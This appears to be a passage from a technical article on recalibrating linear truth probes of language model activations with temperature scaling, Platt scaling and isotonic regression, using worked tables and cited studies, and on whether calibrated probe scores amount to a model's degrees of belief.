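All eight versions classify every statement correctly. Variation in directions unrelated to truth makes both distances longer and the difference between them smaller, so the scores in the middle column are closer to 0.5. Reducing the activations to a few dimensions first, as Cho and colleagues do, can therefore move the scores much closer to 0 or 1 even when it barely changes the ranking.

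One can compare this logit with the correct one when both classes are Gaussian with variance s² in every direction. The correct log-odds use the difference between the squared distances, divided by 2s². Factoring that difference gives

correct logit = z · (‖x − μ₋‖ + ‖x − μ₊‖)/(2s²)

In 4,096 dimensions with s = 1, both distances are usually about 64, so the formula's logits are about 64 times too small. With only a few dimensions, the sum of the distances varies much more between statements, so no single temperature would correct every score exactly, though temperature scaling might still remove most of the error.

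Cho and colleagues compare their classifiers by AUROC, which is unaffected by any of these differences. Their results are good evidence that class means are enough to rank answers, but they don't show that the resulting scores are calibrated. There still seems to be no controlled comparison of mass-mean and LDA truth probes with logistic regression that reports calibration error on the same activations. An informative comparison would have to state the scale of the activations, the number of dimensions and, for LDA, the amount of shrinkage.

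## Recalibrating probe scores, and whether the result is a degree of belief

A researcher can recalibrate a probe whose scores are too extreme or too soft instead of retraining it. Recalibration fits a second, much simpler function that turns the probe's logits into better probabilities. The researcher runs the unchanged probe on a calibration set of labelled statements that it was not trained on, records each statement's logit and label, and fits the function to these pairs. The three usual methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

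### Temperature scaling corrects the length of the weights

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T:

score = σ(z/T)

Temperature scaling chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. They also show that, at the best T, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the loss one would expect if the rescaled scores were the true probabilities. The best T is above 1 for an overconfident probe, whose loss before rescaling is higher than its scores imply, and below 1 for an underconfident probe, whose loss is lower than its scores imply.

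The 1,000 invented statements from the start can serve as a calibration set. For the probe with tripled weights, the best T is about 3, which lowers the log loss from 0.80 to 0.57. For the probe with weights a third as long, the best T is about 1/3, which lowers it from 0.62 to 0.57.

| Share true | Weights ×3, raw | Weights ×1/3, raw | Either probe after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.378 | 0.18 |
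| 0.38 | 0.182 | 0.458 | 0.38 |
| 0.62 | 0.818 | 0.542 | 0.62 |
| 0.82 | 0.989 | 0.622 | 0.82 |

The method softens one probe and sharpens the other until their scores are the same.

### Platt scaling also corrects the intercept

Dividing a logit by a positive number can't change its sign, so temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. If a new text format adds 2 to every logit of the probe with tripled weights, the best temperature becomes about 4.1, but the scores are still wrong after scaling.

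| Share true | Shifted probe, raw | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.076 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.38 | 0.622 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.62 | 0.971 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.82 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept:

score = σ(a·z + b)

Here a is about 1/3 and b is about −2/3, which undoes both the stretching and the shift. Platt (1999) developed the method for support vector machines, whose outputs are not probabilities. Applied to a probe, it is a logistic regression with the probe's logit as its only input.

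Fitting an intercept can greatly improve calibration. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) recalibrates the confidence that 11 small models state in words. On a set of science questions, temperature scaling lowered Gemma3-1B's ECE from 0.687 to only 0.262, while Platt scaling, which also fits an intercept, lowered it to 0.030. Several of the models stated near-certainty but were right about as often as chance, and temperature scaling cannot bring a high confidence below one half.

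### Isotonic regression fits a staircase

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher logit should never get a lower probability. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration labels, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) sets out. The algorithm sorts the statements by logit and gives each one its label as a starting score. Wherever a score is higher than the next one, it merges the two and replaces them with their average, and repeats this until no score is higher than the next.

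For example, suppose eight statements in order of increasing logit have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so each becomes 0.5, as do the fifth and sixth. The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

This function can correct errors that no slope and intercept can, such as those that arise when the true curve is not a sigmoid. But it also gives the top two statements a probability of exactly 1 from only two labels, and the log loss becomes infinite if a later statement with that score is false. *Beyond ECE* (2026) finds the same problem in practice. Because of confident errors, it rated 6 of 15 tree-based classifiers as risky before recalibration, 3 after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression also gives some different scores the same probability. In the study of stated confidence, it reduced the average number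 of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

### No recalibration method improves a poor direction

Temperature scaling keeps the statements in the same order, as does Platt scaling with a positive slope, so neither changes AUROC. Isotonic regression can change the order only by adding ties. In the invented set, no function of the logit lowers the Brier score below 0.192. Recalibration therefore can't recover the information about each statement that a poor direction loses, and it doesn't resolve the earlier conflict between statements about cities and negated ones.

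### Why the calibration labels must be new

If the probe classifies every training statement correctly, recalibrating it on the training set has the same problem as unpenalized logistic regression, but with one weight instead of thousands. The best slope is infinite or, equivalently, the best temperature is zero.

An L2 penalty doesn't prevent this, because recalibration removes its effect. At the penalized minimum, λw equals the negative gradient of the training loss, so lengthening w always lowers that loss. A temperature fitted on the training set is therefore always below 1, and it sharpens the probe even if the probe is already overconfident on new statements. If the probe has no penalty and a finite optimum, w already minimizes the training loss, so the fitted temperature is exactly 1.

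Scikit-learn's user guide *Probability calibration* recommends calibrating on data that was not used to fit the classifier. When labels are scarce, one can use its cross-validated procedure, which repeatedly fits the classifier on one part of the data and the calibrator on the rest, then averages the resulting probabilities. With template statements, a random split is not enough, because it can put a statement in the training set and its paraphrase or negation in the calibration set. All versions of a fact should go on the same side of the split.

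New labels don't always give a positive temperature either. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the best temperature is unique if the probe misclassifies at least one calibration statement and zero if it misclassifies none, which pushes every probability to 0 or 1. On easy statements about cities, a good probe may well classify 100 calibration statements without error. A probe with a true error rate of 3% would do so about 5% of the time, so a perfect result on 100 statements doesn't justify certainty.

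They suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the labels slightly. Platt's original method already smooths the labels. With N₊ true and N₋ false calibration statements, it replaces the label 1 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(N₋ + 2). With 50 of each, the targets are 0.981 and 0.019, and the best slope is finite even if the probe makes no errors.

### How the angle sets the correction

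In theory, the right correction follows from the earlier formula for the share of true statements at a given score. Li and Sur make that share the new score, a method they call angular calibration. Let γ be the standard deviation of the true logit and S that of the probe's logit z, and measure the angle θ between the fitted and true directions after adjusting for the activations' covariance. For centred Gaussian activations and a logistic model without an intercept, this gives

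score = E[ σ( γ cos θ · z/S + γ sin θ · Z ) ]

where E again averages over a standard Gaussian number Z.

To a good approximation, this is the same as multiplying the probe's logit by

a = (γ cos θ / S) / √(1 + (π/8) γ² sin² θ)

The table gives this slope for a probe whose logits have the right spread, with γ = S = 2.

| Angle from the true direction | Slope a | A raw score of 0.88 becomes |
|---|---|---|
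| 0° | 1 | 0.88 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 60° | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the probe is perfectly calibrated and useless.

Li and Sur prove that the corrected scores become calibrated as the numbers of training examples and dimensions grow in proportion, which is the setting where unpenalized logistic regression stays overconfident. They also prove that the scores approach the best estimates of the true probabilities that any function of the same logit can give, as measured by average squared error or log loss.

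Their result on Platt scaling is more useful in practice, because it shows that labels alone can be enough to find the right correction, whereas angular calibration needs the angle and the true curve. If the true curve is the cumulative Gaussian, which closely resembles a rescaled sigmoid, the angular correction has exactly the form of Platt scaling. The fitted a and b then converge to the values implied by the angle as the calibration set grows.

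The accuracy of Platt scaling depends on how many labeled examples it uses. Li and Sur simulated a penalized probe with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 dimensions. With 20,000 calibration examples, Platt scaling gave a slope of 0.340 and an intercept of −0.152, close to the theoretical 0.299 and −0.160. The probe was still visibly miscalibrated after Platt scaling with 100 examples.

One of their three tests on real embeddings with artificial labels used newsgroup posts. The table lists each method's ECE, with results at both 100 and 500 calibration labels for Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

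| Embeddings | Raw | Angular | Platt, 100 | Isotonic, 100 | Platt, 500 | Isotonic, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.139 | 0.025 | 0.093 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Images | 0.124 | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Molecules | 0.139 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

Angular calibration used the true angle, so comparing the other columns is more useful. Platt scaling beats isotonic regression in five of six cases, and both improve with more labels.

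### Recalibration on medical statements

The fullest test on a truth probe is in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and a wrong one. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and colloquial English. They gave each statement to four other models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, along with the question of whether the answer was medically correct.

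The probes were scikit-learn logistic regressions with C = 1, trained on 800 statements from the textbook versions of 400 questions, so λ was 0.00125. The activations had 2,304 to 4,096 entries, far more than the number of statements, so a hyperplane could almost certainly separate the training data. Only the regularization penalty, and possibly the solver's limit of 1,000 iterations, kept the weights finite.

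The resulting scores were too extreme. The probes misclassified 26% to 36% of new textbook statements. An overconfident probe's ECE can be at most its error rate, and each probe's ECE was about three quarters of that maximum.

Mishra and colleagues fitted the calibrators on half of the held-out questions and tested them on the other half, with about 100 statements in each. The table gives the ECE averaged over the four models.

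| Style | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed more than half of the error. Isotonic regression removed less, probably because it overfitted the 100 labels, as Mishra and colleagues suggest. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an ECE above 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration.

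That threshold is too strict for a test this small. With 100 statements in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.07 to 0.10 by chance. The result of 0.086 for the textbook style is therefore compatible with good calibration, while the averages of 0.135 to 0.166 for the other styles probably reflect real miscalibration.

A change of style may explain those errors. Mishra and colleagues say they split the textbook statements and then ran the same protocol for every style, but it is unclear whether they refitted the calibrators each time. The scores shift between styles, so a calibrator fitted only on textbook prose would have the wrong intercept for the others.

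Other probes can also be miscalibrated on new data. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the ranking of a correctness probe carried over from factual questions to mathematics problems, but its probability scale did not. Koyun found that temperature scaling failed to lower the ECE of 49 of 288 image probes, and that a temperature fitted on one dataset worsened calibration on another where the probe itself didn't transfer.

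Recalibration also did not correct the probes' worst mistakes. For one question about p-values, the probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

### Why sharpness can't measure the model's confidence

Two probes with the same direction but different penalties can give the same activation scores of 0.989 and 0.622, as in the first table. Platt scaling changes both scores to 0.82, because the fitted slope cancels the length of w. A raw score close to 1 is therefore no evidence that the model holds a strong belief.

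The cancellation is exact only if Platt scaling uses the logits. A sigmoid fitted to the scores themselves gives almost the same output for 0.9999 and 0.999999, although their logits are 9.2 and 13.8. In practice, changing the penalty also rotates w slightly, so the recalibrated scores agree only approximately. Two calibrated probes can even disagree widely, as the mass-mean and LDA probes did when they gave the same activation scores of 0.77 and 0.995.

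One reply is that recalibration removes only the arbitrary part of the score. Statements scored 0.82 and 0.62 have different activations, and a larger share of those scored 0.82 are true, so the model's internal state carries graded information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* supports this reply with a correctness probe that was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The probe kept this advantage on two other sets of questions, and it could give a score partway through the model's reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer.

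But graded information about truth is not the same as a degree of belief. The recalibrated score of 0.82 is the fraction of calibration statements with similar logits that are true, so it depends on the calibration set. Suppose a researcher recalibrates the same probe on a set in which 90% of the statements are true instead of 50%, with everything else unchanged. The odds of "true" are multiplied by nine, and the score rises from 0.82 to 0.976 even though the language model is the same.

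A person could be completely certain of every answer and right 82% of the time. An observer who knows this record should give each answer a probability of 0.82, even though the person's own confidence is 1. A recalibrated probe's score is like the observer's probability. It also can't be used to tell whether the model is overconfident, because recalibration replaces whatever confidence the model had with the observed frequency of truth.

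In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue more broadly that even if language models have credences (degrees of belief), researchers' claims about those credences may be generally false, because the methods used may not measure them reliably. They also argue that researchers mean these claims literally and that such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive.

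### Four standards for a belief-like score

Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for a belief-like representation, which can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Credences are accurate if they score well on a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, on questions where one expects the model to know the answer. Recalibration is designed to improve this score, so the improvement is evidence about the calibrator. Evidence about the model has to come from what recalibration doesn't change, such as how the probe ranks claims. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims the model can't know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, where a sensible credence is near one half.

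Coherence requires the scores to obey the rules of probability and to stay the same when only the wording changes. Recalibration can make the scores less coherent. If a statement has a logit of 1 and its negation has a logit of −1, their scores add up to 1 at any temperature, but adding a Platt intercept of 0.5 raises the sum to 1.20.

The temperature can instead be chosen to make the scores coherent, which requires no truth labels, but such a temperature doesn't always exist. Suppose a city must be in one of three countries, and the statements placing it in each country have logits of 0.5, −1 and −1. Their raw scores add up to 1.16, and a temperature of 0.57 brings the total to 1. With logits of 1, −1 and −1, however, the total stays above 1 at every finite temperature. Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that many properties other than belief are coherent, such as what most Westerners think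 is true.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The medical probes' rankings meet this standard better than their scores do. AUROC fell by only about 0.10 on average when the probes moved from textbook prose to the other styles.

Finally, the model has to use the representation to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence that models use a direction, but not that they use any particular scale of scores. A test for degrees of belief would have to show that the model's output is more tentative for a statement scored 0.62 than for one scored 0.95.

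### A study that calibrates its probes and stops short of credence

Dies and colleagues go further than most in treating probe scores as degrees of belief. They trained probes on 12 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The probes classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. About 55% of the statements were used for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing, and no entity appeared in more than one part. They calibrated the probes with a logistic regression on the three raw scores, a multiclass version of Platt scaling.

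They used the calibrated scores to measure how stable a belief is. For each statement P that the probe classified as true, they took every other statement x that the probe did not classify as false and had the model read "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these x for which the score for "true" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest score for "true" among the model's apparent beliefs.

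The scores were nearly coherent. At most 0.21% of the pairs obeyed the rules exactly, but the typical adjustment needed was only 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. Dies and colleagues also tested for a link to behaviour by matching beliefs with similar scores and challenging the model about each one three times. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of them.

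Even so, they don't equate the calibrated score with a unique credence inside the model, and their own checks support this caution. A second way of estimating conditional belief gave a similar ranking of beliefs by stability but very different absolute values. A mass-mean probe with the same calibration step gave scores that were less coherent and more weakly linked to behaviour.

A scale for the model's own confidence might come from its behaviour instead of truth labels. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden degree of belief from many of a model's responses about the same case and tests how well this inferred belief predicts the model's other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of that predictive performance. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary, and the inferred belief was less coherently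 related to what the models did.
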